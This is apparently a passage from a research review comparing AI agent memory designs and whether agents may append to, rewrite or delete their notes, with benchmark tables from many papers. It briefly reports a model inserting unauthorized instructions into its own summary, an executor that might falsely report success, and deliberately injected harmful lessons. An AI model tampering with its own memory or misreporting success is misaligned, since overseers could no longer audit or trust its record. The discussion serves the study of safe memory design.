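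| AMA-Bench stream | 45.4 | 46.1 | +0.7 | 1.30 million | 869,000 |
| ContextBench KV Store | 99.9 | 97.4 | −2.5 | 8.60 million (both ContextBench tasks) | 2.51 million (both ContextBench tasks) |
| ContextBench Log Triage | 50.0 | 95.3 | +45.3 | as above | as above |
| Mean score | 56.3 | 66.4 | +10.1 | | |

Before training, the MemGPT-style agent averaged 54.1 and GrepMem averaged 60.5. GrepMem also used fewer tokens on every benchmark, so its lead can't be due to a larger token budget.

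But the lead comes almost entirely from Log Triage. A gap of 45.3 points on one task out of five adds 9.1 points to the difference between the means. Without that task, the means are

MemGPT-style: (39.9 + 46.4 + 45.4 + 99.9) / 4 = 57.9

GrepMem: (46.9 + 46.3 + 46.1 + 97.4) / 4 = 59.2

and the lead falls from 10.1 points to 1.3. The same calculation on the scores before training gives 55.4 and 56.9.

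A typical counting question in Log Triage asks how many error lines came from the billing service. The GrepMem agent can answer with one search in count-only mode, however long the log is. The MemGPT-style agent's search counts messages, each of which contains a batch of 14 to 54 log lines, so the agent has to read the batches and count the lines itself. Search results show five batches per page, and the agent may use its memory tools in at most eight replies per question. If each reply fetches one page, the agent sees at most 40 batches, but the longest log, at 12,800 lines, fills at least 237.

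The MemGPT-style agent scored about 50% on logs of every length. It may have correctly answered the questions about single entries and failed the ones that required counting, but the published figure doesn't separate the two.

Giving this agent GrepMem's search tool would probably close most of the gap. Shao and colleagues' own results on ContextBench support this. Their agents could rewrite their entire working context and any other file, and could run ordinary commands, including grep. With no advice on managing its context, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0% on Log Triage. It scored 100% on the development questions after a stronger model refined written instructions for it. An agent with full write access can therefore count log entries accurately if it has a suitable tool and knows how to use it.

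On the "file" version of AMA-Bench, Yang and colleagues gave both agents the same pattern-search tool for the source material, and the agents' scores differed by 0.1 points.

### Why summaries do well on questions about causes

On the "stream" version of AMA-Bench, four of the five designs scored within 1.2 points of each other after training. One of the four was SUPO, which compacts its context the same way GrepMem does but cannot search what it has removed. SUPO scored 45.2% and GrepMem scored 46.1%. On ContextBench, SUPO scored only 13.9% and 6.6%.

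Yang and colleagues attribute this to the questions. Many AMA-Bench questions are about what caused something, what had to happen before an action could succeed, or how a situation had changed. An agent can record in one short sentence that an export failed because the login had expired, but it has to copy a random 24-word value in full, and it can't copy thousands of those into a summary. Text search also helps less with causes, because the agent has to guess which words appear near the relevant event. The GrepMem agent searched about 19 times per record and used 2.3 times as many tokens as SUPO, for a gain of 0.9 points.

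The test was also fairly easy for methods that rely on summaries, since 124 of the 189 records fit in the context window. On the 65 longer records, GrepMem scored 41.7%, the MemGPT-style agent 40.6% and SUPO 39.4%. GrepMem's gain over SUPO on these records was not statistically significant.

Zhao and colleagues found much larger differences between memory systems on the same benchmark. Every system used Qwen3-32B, with no training specific to that system, and processed a whole record before answering. MemGPT answered 33.0% of questions correctly, and the version of Mem0 in its 2025 paper answered 21.0%. A single keyword search of the raw record reached 34.4%, and the model scored 51.8% when it read the whole record. These figures suggest that extraction tuned for conversation discards much of what matters in an agent's working record. The loss also affected performance on tasks. In a text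 adventure, the same agent succeeded in 30.0% of attempts with Mem0 and 47.5% with the full history.

The researchers' own system, AMA-Agent, scored highest in that comparison, at 57.2%. It uses a language model to convert each step into a graph of states and causes, which the agent then searches. When the researchers replaced the graph with a plain index of the original text, the score fell to 43%. This is the best evidence among these experiments that a log alone may not be enough for questions about causes. But a separate process can build such a graph beside an unaltered log, so an append-only rule would prevent this only if it also banned derived indexes.

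### How far the result can be trusted

Apart from Log Triage, GrepMem had a sizeable lead only on BCP-Multi. Differences in search may explain that lead too. The MemGPT-style agent's history search returns whole messages, while GrepMem returns a few matching lines. A message containing one document can run to 8,192 tokens, a quarter of the context window.

The seven-point lead is also less secure than a test of 828 questions would suggest. SUPO scored 45.2% on BCP-Multi before training, above GrepMem's 40.9%. It scored 42.9% at the second-to-last evaluation and 38.1% at the final one. Yang and colleagues' confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, and swings this large make a seven-point difference hard to interpret.

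The model has only nine billion parameters, and a larger one might take better notes or write better searches. The same researchers built both the log design and its rival, and their training mixture included practice on streams like those in ContextBench. Every episode began with an empty memory and ended with the task, so no agent could learn from an earlier attempt at the same kind of task. The experiment also included nothing like the case of James, in which an agent corrects a note because it will need the right version a week later.

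The five scores give a capability cost of −10.1 points, meaning that the agent did better under the restriction. But the definition of capability cost requires both agents to have the same search tools, and in this experiment they did not. A more cautious conclusion is that removing the notepad and archive did not measurably hurt the agent's performance within a single session. Isolating the effect of the writable stores would require giving both agents the same search tool.

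No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment or run the two designs on a frontier model. The nearest independent test is in *AMBER*, where Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks on realistic websites. At each step, their agent writes a free-form note, and the harness adds it to a list that the agent sees in full at every later step but can't change. In the comparison version, the agent rewrites a single block of memory at each step. Both versions used the same model, training strategy and websites. Neither depends on search, so this test avoids the main weakness of the GrepMem comparison.

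The append-only version succeeded 4.09 percentage points more often on average. The agents that rewrote their memory deleted error messages from the websites and facts they needed later, so they repeated their mistakes. But rewriting did as well as appending when Savadikar and colleagues first trained the agent on much more expensive, curated examples. They conclude that carrying a fact through many rewrites is hard to learn, though possible. A stronger model might therefore lose nothing by rewriting. The AMBER agent chooses what to record, so the result supports a ban on changing notes but is little evidence for or against a ban on writing them.

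### Memex(RL): an index that the agent writes

An agent can find something by text search only if it can guess the words in the log. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MEMEX(RL)*, address this by having the agent label its own records. When its context grows long, the agent writes a short summary with an index of labels and descriptions. It saves the material behind each label in an archive outside its context window and later retrieves it by naming the label. In one example, an agent fixing a bug in a mathematics library used a label to point to lines 140 to 206 of the relevant source file.

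The agent can write an archive entry in its own words or have the harness copy a passage exactly. To copy a passage, the agent quotes a few words from its beginning, middle and end, and the harness saves everything between.

Memex is a form of self-edited memory, though it resembles a log. The agent chooses what evidence to save, and anything else disappears from its memory when the context resets. Wang and colleagues' claim that their design compresses the context "without discarding evidence" holds only for the saved evidence. In the published algorithm, saving new material under an existing label would also replace the old material.

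The researchers tested it on a harder version of ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They let the agent look around only once and cut its summaries to 300 tokens, which forced it to use the archive. Training raised the success rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 24.2% to 85.6% and reduced the peak working context from 16,934 to 9,634 tokens. The trained agent retrieved archived material six or seven times per episode, up from about once. These results show that a model can learn to keep a useful index, but not whether the agent's selection is any better than a complete log, because the researchers only compared the same design before and after training.

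A write restriction could preserve most of the benefit if the harness recorded everything and the agent wrote only an index to the record. GrepMem already comes close to this. Its compaction prompt includes an instruction to list the identifiers of the documents that support each finding, and the agent can later search the log for them.

### Restricting the log and restricting working summaries

An append-only log stops an agent from changing the record of its past, but the GrepMem agent still writes a summary at every compaction and then works from it. On BCP-Multi, it did this about 25 times per episode. If a summary wrongly states that a user has approved a payment, the original conversation remains in the log, but the agent may never look it up.

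Shao and colleagues cite a September 2026 report from OpenAI about a model that inserted unauthorized instructions into its own summary, and the instructions then affected how it carried out the task. A harness that logs both the summary and the messages it replaced would let an auditor discover such a case afterwards, but preventing it would require some control over the summary itself.

The other designs that Yang and colleagues trained suggest how a ban on summaries would affect performance. In one, called masking, the agent never writes a summary. The harness instead replaces the oldest tool results with a placeholder and normally leaves the agent's own messages in place. Before training, masking averaged 24.4% over the five tasks, compared with 30.0% for SUPO, which relies on summaries. On BCP-Multi, the gap before training was wider, with masking at 18.6% and SUPO at 45.2%. After training,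 masking averaged 30.3% and SUPO 29.8%. Banning summaries may therefore lower a model's scores substantially unless it has been trained to work without them.

Frontier models seem to work well from their own summaries. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on software engineering, research and tool-use tasks while compacting their contexts frequently. They report little or no loss of accuracy. On long programming tasks, where the code also preserves much of the earlier work, performance did not collapse even when the model took at most one action before each new context. The result suggests that a strong agent may not need an editable store to finish a single task if it is still allowed to write summaries.

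Shao and colleagues let models edit any part of their working context at any time. On ten tasks that each gave the agent up to 12 hours to improve a piece of software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.0 with free editing and 42.3 with summaries written at a fixed threshold. Qwen3.6-27B scored 44.6 and 42.3, respectively. These runs had a budget of 32,000 tokens of context. When the budget was 128,000 tokens, Qwen3.6-27B scored 47.3 with free editing and 47.8 with summaries. The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B under both arrangements. On research questions, it scored 42.5% with free editing and 42.1% with summaries, but free editing needed about 40% less computation.

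A rule against free editing of the working context could thus lower a capable model's score by several points when its window is small, even if a rule protecting the log does not lower it at all. Nobody appears to have combined masking with a searchable log. Doing so would show how well an agent works when it writes neither stored notes nor summaries.

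## Gains reported for agents that write their own lessons

The strongest case for self-edited memory comes from agents that work through a series of related tasks and write down what they learn. Some developers report that this more than doubled a model's score without retraining. The GrepMem agents could not carry lessons from one task to the next.

A log records what happened but not the lessons to be drawn from it. In Game of 24, a puzzle from one of these studies, the player must combine four numbers to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). A log of 50 such puzzles contains 50 attempts, but it may not contain the general lesson that a short program can try every combination. The agent must also work out which facts in the log are current, as in James's case. Outdated methods stay in the log beside their replacements, so an agent that retrieves an old attempt may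 copy its mistake.

Written lessons spare the agent this work on later tasks and may also improve its results. Measuring the improvement requires comparing the lessons with a raw record of the same experience. An agent with lessons will often beat one with no memory, but so might an agent that can reread its earlier attempts. Several of the best-known papers compare lessons only with no memory or with other systems that write lessons.

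### Dynamic Cheatsheet

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, had models answer a series of questions while maintaining a single text of strategies, formulas and code. They describe the loop with two equations:

*y*ᵢ = Gen(*x*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ)

*M*ᵢ₊₁ = Cur(*M*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

The generator answers each question with the memory in its context. The curator, which is the same model with different instructions, then rewrites the memory. It can add a method that seems to have worked, correct or remove one that failed, and shorten the rest. The curator gets no feedback on whether the answer was right, so it has to assess the answer itself. In a second version, the curator retrieves the three most similar earlier questions, with the model's answers, and updates the memory before the generator attempts the new question.

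With this second version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on 133 questions from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 6.7% to 40.6%. GPT-4o's score on Game of 24 rose from 10% to 99%.

Suzgun and colleagues also ran two controls that help explain these gains. In one, the model received the same instructions for solving problems and writing code, but its memory stayed empty. In the other, it received the three most similar earlier questions and answers word for word, much as it would from an append-only log with a fixed search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the tasks. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and in equation balancing the model fills in missing arithmetic signs.

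| Task | Model | Plain prompt | New instructions, empty memory | Raw earlier answers | Curated memory with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2020–24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 40.6 |
| AIME 2020–24 | GPT-4o | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 57.1 | 57.1 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
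| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 99.0 |
| Equation balancing | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 97.8 |
| Equation balancing | GPT-4o | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100 | 99.2 |

Claude gained 33.9 points on the AIME questions. The new instructions accounted for 23.4 of those points, seeing raw answers for another 9.0, and curation for the remaining 1.5, or two questions out of 133. Curated memory with retrieval scored about four points higher than raw answers on average across both models and all six exam-style tests, though two of those tests had only 30 questions each.

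Curation mattered far more on some puzzles. Early in the Game of 24 series, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tried every combination. The curator saved the program, and GPT-4o reused it on almost every later puzzle. With saved raw answers instead, GPT-4o scored only 6%, perhaps because most of the answers it retrieved showed arithmetic done by hand. On the equation-balancing puzzles, however, raw answers were enough for GPT-4o to balance every equation correctly. Claude gained little on Game of 24 with either kind of memory because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand. Curation therefore seems most valuable when one discovery solves a whole class of tasks, although a person who knew of the program could also have put it in a read-only store.

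Suzgun and colleagues base their argument against keeping raw records mainly on a different comparison, in which the model received all its earlier questions and answers at once. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, Claude scored 26.7% this way, 50.0% with the first version of the curated memory, and 43.3% with only the three most similar raw answers. Most of the gap between the first two scores therefore comes from giving the model too much text, which a better search can fix without any rewriting.

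Curation also depends on a capable model. GPT-4o mini scored 16.7% on AIME 2024 with a plain prompt and 13.3% with curated memory and retrieval. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that small models find too few correct methods to build a good memory. They also saw models abbreviate the memory as they rewrote it, sometimes replacing a passage with a note that the earlier content was preserved.

### ACE: adding entries instead of rewriting the whole

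Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, found a severe case of this when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a simulation in which an agent writes code to operate everyday apps such as email. After 60 updates, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory. The researchers, one of whom had also worked on Dynamic Cheatsheet, call this context collapse.

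ACE keeps its memory as a list of short entries called a playbook. A generator attempts the task, and a reflector reviews the record to identify what helped and what went wrong. A curator then writes a few new entries, which ordinary code merges into the list. Each entry has an identifier and counters that show how often the generator marked it helpful or harmful. The code updates these counters in place and removes entries that are nearly identical in meaning to others. All three roles use the same model, and none rewrites the whole playbook.

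With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4% when the reflector had the correct answers to the training tasks, and to 57.2% when it had to rely on signals such as whether the code ran. In a separate test on AppWorld's easier tasks, the average was 53.3% without memory, 56.9% with a version of ACE that lacked incremental updates, and 70.3% with the normal version. Most of the gain disappeared without incremental updates, which add entries one at a time. These results support letting an agent add lessons, but they suggest that letting it rewrite its memory freely is risky.

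In the runs that scored 59.4% and 57.2%, ACE built the playbook from training tasks and left it unchanged during the test. A developer could do the same under a rule that barred deployed agents from writing to their own memory, and could have people review the playbook before release. In another run, ACE started with a prebuilt playbook and kept adding to it during the test, without seeing correct answers. It averaged 59.5%, 2.3 points more than the fixed playbook built without answers. It scored about 8 points lower on the easier tasks but nearly 13 points higher on the harder ones, so a ban on writing after deployment could lower scores on unfamiliar, difficult work by much more than the average suggests.

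Zhang and colleagues report that ACE scored 7.6 points higher than Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld (59.5% versus 51.9%), but ACE had a head start on training tasks. Without it, ACE scored 56.1%, a lead of 4.2 points.

The ACE experiments did not include a comparison with raw records of the agent's own attempts, though other researchers have since made one. The closest baseline filled the prompt with worked examples and scored 46.0%, but the agent could not search for examples relevant to its task. The agent also used more tokens with a playbook. In one test, it read about 366,000 input tokens per task, compared with about 172,000 with no memory. The 17-point gain therefore shows that a detailed playbook is useful, but not how much better it is than a searchable log.

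The quality of the lessons depends on the feedback. On FiNER, a test of labelling items in financial reports, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% with no memory. When ACE updated its playbook after each test question, the score rose to 76.7% if ACE had access to the correct answers but fell to 67.3% if it did not. Zhang and colleagues also instructed a reflector to produce harmful lessons while ACE was learning from training questions. The model scored 78.3% with no harmful updates, 76.1% when one in five was harmful, and 66.7% when all were.

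ACE also helped a newer model, GPT-5.1, which scored 54.2% on AppWorld's easier tasks without memory and 65.8% when ACE added lessons during the test. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a rival system in which an agent revises both the lessons and the procedure for writing them. The system reportedly achieved higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with 4.8 times fewer attempts. Its memory ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, which suggests that no single way of writing lessons suits all kinds of work.

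### ReasoningBank: a comparison with raw attempts

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares written lessons with raw records more directly. Its agent carries out a series of tasks on websites. Before each task, the harness finds relevant lessons by similarity of meaning and adds them to the agent's instructions. After the task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct result, and extracts several lessons. These are strategies to reuse if the attempt succeeded and warnings if it failed. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. The system adds the new lessons to the store without changing the old ones.

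The table gives success rates on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. The raw attempts come from Synapse, an earlier system that retrieves records of past tasks. Agent Workflow Memory, another earlier system, stores routines it extracts from successful attempts.

| Model | No memory | Raw attempts (Synapse) | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
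| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

Agents with raw attempts in memory scored 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than agents with no memory, and agents with ReasoningBank scored a further 3.7 to 6.7 points higher. Agents with ReasoningBank also took fewer steps per task. ReasoningBank's gains over raw attempts appeared with all three models and were similar in size to the four-point average advantage of curated memory in Dynamic Cheatsheet's exam-style tests.

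ReasoningBank and Synapse still differ in more than the form of their memory. Ouyang and colleagues describe Synapse as reusing successful attempts, while ReasoningBank also learns from failures, but a complete log would contain those failures too. Synapse also does not let the agent search with its own queries, an ability that made a large difference in the ReFind experiments. A well-designed log might therefore close part of the gap.

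ReasoningBank would comply with a rule that let an agent add notes but not change or delete them. It would violate a stricter rule that let only the harness record anything, unless a separate process wrote the lessons. The evidence that lessons help more than raw records is therefore also evidence that an agent can benefit from adding notes without editing old ones.

*SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same lead author, found that these gains do not extend to every kind of task. With a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, ReasoningBank raised success in ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, from 47.9% to 55.7%, but the average on mathematics and science questions stayed at 69.6%. With the larger Qwen3-32B, success on a simulated shopping site fell from 12.2% to 11.2%. The researchers suggest that tasks with many steps offer more reusable procedures, such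 as where to look for an object or how to recover from a failed action.

### Training a model to manage its own memory

Dynamic Cheatsheet, ACE and ReasoningBank all rely on prompting. A model might make better use of its write permissions if developers trained it to manage memory. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, present AgeMem, which gives the acting agent six tools:

| Tool | What it does |
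|---|---|
| ADD | Saves a new entry in the persistent store |
| UPDATE | Replaces the content of an existing entry |
| DELETE | Removes an entry |
| RETRIEVE | Copies the most relevant entries into the agent's context |
| SUMMARY | Replaces part of the context with a summary |
| FILTER | Removes messages that match a description of unwanted content |

Each training episode has three stages. The agent first encounters background information in a casual conversation and can save whatever seems useful. The harness then clears the context, keeps the persistent store, and sends the agent irrelevant messages, which it should learn to filter out or summarize. Finally, the agent receives a question and has to retrieve what it saved, because it can no longer see the original conversation.

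The reward at the end combines a score for the answer with scores for managing the context and the store, minus penalties for exceeding the limits on turns or tokens. Training uses a version of GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same task:

*A* = (*R* − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here *R* is the reward for one attempt, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training applies the resulting value *A* to every step of the attempt, so if saving a fact in the first stage leads to a better answer in the third, training makes similar decisions more likely.

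Yu and colleagues trained AgeMem only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, then tested it on five benchmarks. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B as percentages, although the benchmarks measure success in different ways.

| Benchmark | No memory | Mem0 | AgeMem before training | AgeMem after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 27.2 | 37.5 | 37.9 | 41.1 |
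| SciWorld (simple science tasks) | 13.8 | 27.0 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| PDDL (planning problems) | 10.2 | 14.0 | 8.9 | 17.3 |
| BabyAI (following instructions) | 50.8 | 60.6 | 46.3 | 61.4 |
| HotpotQA | 38.4 | 46.7 | 45.4 | 54.4 |
| Mean | 28.1 | 37.1 | 33.4 | 42.0 |

Mem0 had the highest mean among the rival systems. With Qwen3-4B, trained AgeMem raised the mean from 44.0% without memory to 54.3%, while the best rival reached 45.7%. With Qwen2.5-7B, untrained AgeMem did worse than no memory on two of the five benchmarks, so giving a small model more control over its memory can hurt its performance until it learns to use that control.

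The main results include no raw-log baseline, and the researchers did not train the rival systems or the agent without memory in the same way. Some of the 8.5 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained from training may therefore reflect better reasoning or tool use in general. The trained agents also rarely updated or deleted entries. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B made an average of 1.64 additions, 0.13 updates and 0.08 deletions per episode, and Qwen3-4B made 2.64, 0.34 and 0.22. Additions made up more than 80% of changes to the store for both models, even though the reward included a bonus for any update or deletion. The facts in a HotpotQA question do not change during the episode, so the agent has little to correct. AgeMem therefore provides some evidence that training improves what an agent saves, but hardly any about the value of rewriting.

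Memory-R1 (Yan et al., 2025) also uses reinforcement learning to train memory operations. Yu and colleagues group it with systems that assign storage to a specialized memory manager. They argue that such systems usually train one aspect of memory and leave others, such as retrieval or summarizing, to fixed rules or separate components.

In *MemSearcher*, Yuan, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After each search, the agent rewrites its short memory to combine the old contents with what it just found. The memory lasts for only one question, so it resembles the working summaries in GrepMem more than a persistent store. With a seven-billion-parameter model, MemSearcher averaged 48.9% over seven question sets. The best rival of the same size, ReSearch, which keeps the full history in its context, averaged 43.6%.

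This comparison does use a raw record, but different teams trained the two agents, and training had a large effect. MemSearcher averaged only 25.8% before it was trained. An agent may benefit from condensing what it reads even if repeatedly rewriting its own notes hurts its performance. That would reconcile this result with AMBER, where agents that appended notes did better than agents that rewrote their memory. AMBER's append-only list contained short notes, while ReSearch's history was full of retrieved passages, many of them irrelevant.

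### SkillOS: one model acts and another writes

SkillOS uses an executor to perform tasks and a separate curator to edit a collection of skills, which are text files that explain when and how to use a procedure. The executor can read the skills but never edits them. After each task, the curator reads the record of the attempt and can insert, update or delete skills. Training changes only the curator.

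The difficulty in training a curator is that a new skill proves useful only when a later task calls for it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore group related tasks and start each group with an empty collection. If the group *G* contains |*G*| tasks, the main part of the curator's reward is

*r* = (1 / (|*G*| − 1)) × Σ success(*i*), for *i* = 2, …, |*G*|

The main reward is the executor's success rate on every task after the first, which it attempts before any skills exist. Smaller rewards encourage well-written, concise skills and valid edits. When the researchers trained on unrelated tasks instead of groups of related ones, ALFWorld success was 57.3%, compared with 61.2% for the full method.

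The ALFWorld results below are averages over three runs. In the ReasoningBank column, an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the lessons.

| Executor | No memory | ReasoningBank | SkillOS, untrained Qwen3-8B curator | SkillOS, trained Qwen3-8B curator | SkillOS, Gemini 2.5 Pro as curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 55.7 | 53.1 | 61.2 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.5 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 68.6 | 63.6 |
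| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4 | 71.4 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 79.3 |

An executor that could not write to its memory still scored about 13 or 14 points higher than it did with no memory. A rule that barred only the acting agent from editing memory would permit this design, as it would Mem0's pipeline. Developers would not always need to train the curator, since an untrained Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well as a trained curator when the executor was also Gemini 2.5 Pro. The untrained curator helped the smallest executor much less, perhaps because the skills it wrote did not suit a weaker model.

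Even with this separation, the memory still depends on the executor, because the curator works from the executor's transcript and from a judgment of success that the executor's own model supplies. If the executor wrongly reported success, the curator could still save a bad method. A developer could reduce this risk by judging success with a check outside the executor's control, such as a test of whether the task was complete.

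SkillOS also lacks a raw-log baseline in its main results, so its gain over no memory mixes the benefit of having past experience with the benefit of writing it up. The comparison with ReasoningBank is more informative about permissions. ReasoningBank only adds lessons, yet it scored slightly higher with all three executors than SkillOS did with an untrained curator that could also update and delete entries. The differences of 0.7 to 2.6 points are small relative to the variation between runs, and the two systems store different kinds of text. Still, the results give no sign that an untrained model of this size benefits from the extra permissions.

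Early in training, the curator mostly inserted new skills. It then increasingly revised existing ones, while deletions remained rare. The revised skills more often included instructions for handling failures and for departing from the usual procedure. Among these systems, this is the best indication that a model can learn to rewrite skills productively, but Ouyang and colleagues did not train a curator that could only insert. Such a curator might have learned to write equally good skills from the start, or to add a correction whenever an old skill proved wrong.

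## Removing one write operation at a time

SkillOS, ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet differ from their rivals in so many ways that it is hard to judge the effect of any single permission from their scores. D. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested permissions more directly in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They kept the model, the tasks and the order of experience the same, and removed the model's ability to rewrite its lessons, to delete them, or to see the old ones while writing new ones. The model did worst when it had all of these abilities, and best when it wrote no lessons and kept its solved examples unchanged.

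### How ARC-AGI Stream works

ARC-AGI is a collection of puzzles in which the solver studies pairs of coloured grids and works out the rule that turns each input grid into its output. The researchers built ARC-AGI Stream, which generates such puzzles automatically. Each puzzle combines one of six ways of selecting objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven operations, such as recolouring or shifting them. The model sees ten pairs of grids and must write a Python function that turns the inputs into the outputs. Because the researchers know which rule produced each puzzle, they can tell when a lesson has mixed up two kinds of puzzle.

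The agent works through a stream of puzzles and keeps two stores, one for raw episodes, each a puzzle and its solution, and one for lessons in prose. It can retain an episode, delete an entry, or consolidate several episodes into lessons. In forced mode it must consolidate at every step, and no raw episode survives to the next. In free mode it chooses among the three actions. In a third mode it can retain and delete episodes but not consolidate them. The researchers then test the agent on 50 new puzzles from the same six families.

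Consolidation removes memories as well as combining them. The episodes that go into a lesson are removed from the episode store, and the model rewrites its entire list of lessons. An old lesson is lost unless the model keeps it by citing its number or merges it with others. In one recorded step, the model had a single lesson, about puzzles that place two grids side by side. After solving two puzzles about frames, it wrote two lessons about frames and left out the old one, although nothing in the new puzzles contradicted it.

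### Rewriting hurt and deleting helped

In the main ablation (an experiment that removes parts of a procedure to measure what each contributes), GPT-5.4 had to update its lessons after every puzzle. The table shows its accuracy on the test puzzles after 400 updates, along with the nearest step on the ladder of permissions.

| What the model could do | Nearest step on the ladder | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
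| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | Agent may rewrite in place | 43.2 |
| Add lessons only, with earlier ones visible | Agent may add | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons | Agent may add and delete | 64.0 |
| Add lessons only, with earlier ones hidden | Agent may add | 70.0 |
| Write no lessons and use the raw episodes | Append-only log written by the harness | 76.6 |

With no memory at all, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6%. Nobody tested a human-curated store.

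Full access and the version that could add and delete differ only in whether the model may rewrite, so comparing them shows the effect of rewriting most clearly. Banning rewriting raised accuracy by 20.8 points. Banning deletion as well lowered it by 14.0 points, leaving the add-only version 6.8 points above full access. Zhang and colleagues present the 6.8 points as the gain from forbidding rewriting, but that figure also includes the loss from banning deletion.

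This is evidence against a strict append-only rule for an agent's notes. The model receives every stored lesson with every puzzle, so a bad lesson that it cannot remove keeps misleading it. The researchers found a similar case in WebShop, a simulated online shop. One of the eight procedures in an agent's memory was to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, but it didn't define "suitable". Agents got stuck turning pages, and they completed more purchases after the researchers removed that procedure.

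The 20.8-point gap is surprising, since a model that can delete and add entries can effectively rewrite them. *OpsMem* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing software failures that revises its entries this way, subject to review by a coordinating agent. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the two interfaces lead models to edit differently. A model asked for a whole new list is likely to merge and rephrase entries that needed no change, whereas a delete command requires it to choose an entry to remove. If so, banning rewrites would stop helping once a model began routinely deleting lessons and adding them back in slightly different words.

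Hiding earlier lessons from the model while it wrote new ones raised the add-only score by 20 points, presumably because old mistakes no longer influenced new lessons. The ladder has no step for this change because it concerns what the model may read while writing. But when the model updated its memory after every eight puzzles instead of after each one, hiding the lessons lowered accuracy by 2 to 14 points. The model could not see what it had already written, so it stored nearly five times as many entries, which eventually overflowed its context window.

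The individual scores in the ablation are uncertain. With 50 test puzzles, each puzzle is worth two points. The scores for the three restricted versions have no error bars and seem to be from single runs, while the 43.2% is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. However, the researchers also ran the restricted versions in free mode and with updates after every eight puzzles, and measured accuracy at three points in each run. The version that could add and delete beat full access in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 17.4 points. It beat the add-only version in eight of the 12, by an average of 5.3 points. The measurements within a run are not independent, but they leave little doubt that rewriting lowered accuracy in this setting. The benefit of deletion is probably real but smaller than 14 points.

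The high score for raw episodes is partly due to the test's design. The six selection rules and seven operations make only 42 combinations, so a stream of 400 solved puzzles contains nine or ten examples of each on average. For most test puzzles, the model could probably find a working program for almost the same task and adapt it. The researchers also supplied correct solutions, whereas a real agent's log would include its failures. In the ReasoningBank experiments, where agents drew on their own attempts at web tasks, raw records raised scores by only about one point.

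Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between 70.0% and 76.6% to information lost when the model first turns an episode into a lesson. But the model scored 76.6% with solutions stored as code, and 70.4% when the episodes were in ordinary language, like the lessons. The gap may therefore reflect the advantage of having code to copy.

### How lessons go wrong

Rewriting damaged the stored lessons in three ways. One is wrong grouping, in which the model combines episodes that have no common rule. In one forced run, a lesson about keeping the objects inside a frame gained an instruction to look for an object of the same shape outside the frame and, if there was one, to mark the centre of the object inside. None of the six families works that way. The model can tell the families apart if it has time. In free mode it stored examples of all six, but only after seeing 568 puzzles. In forced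 mode, with eight new puzzles at each step, it had to generalize long before that.

Repeated merging can reduce a varied memory to a single rule. After GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles from all six families ten times, its memory contained one lesson: find the frame, erase everything outside it, and hollow out what remains. The researchers then gave it a puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. GPT-5.4 wrote a correct program without memory, but with the lesson in its context, it mistook an object of that colour for a frame, followed the remaining steps, and produced an empty grid.

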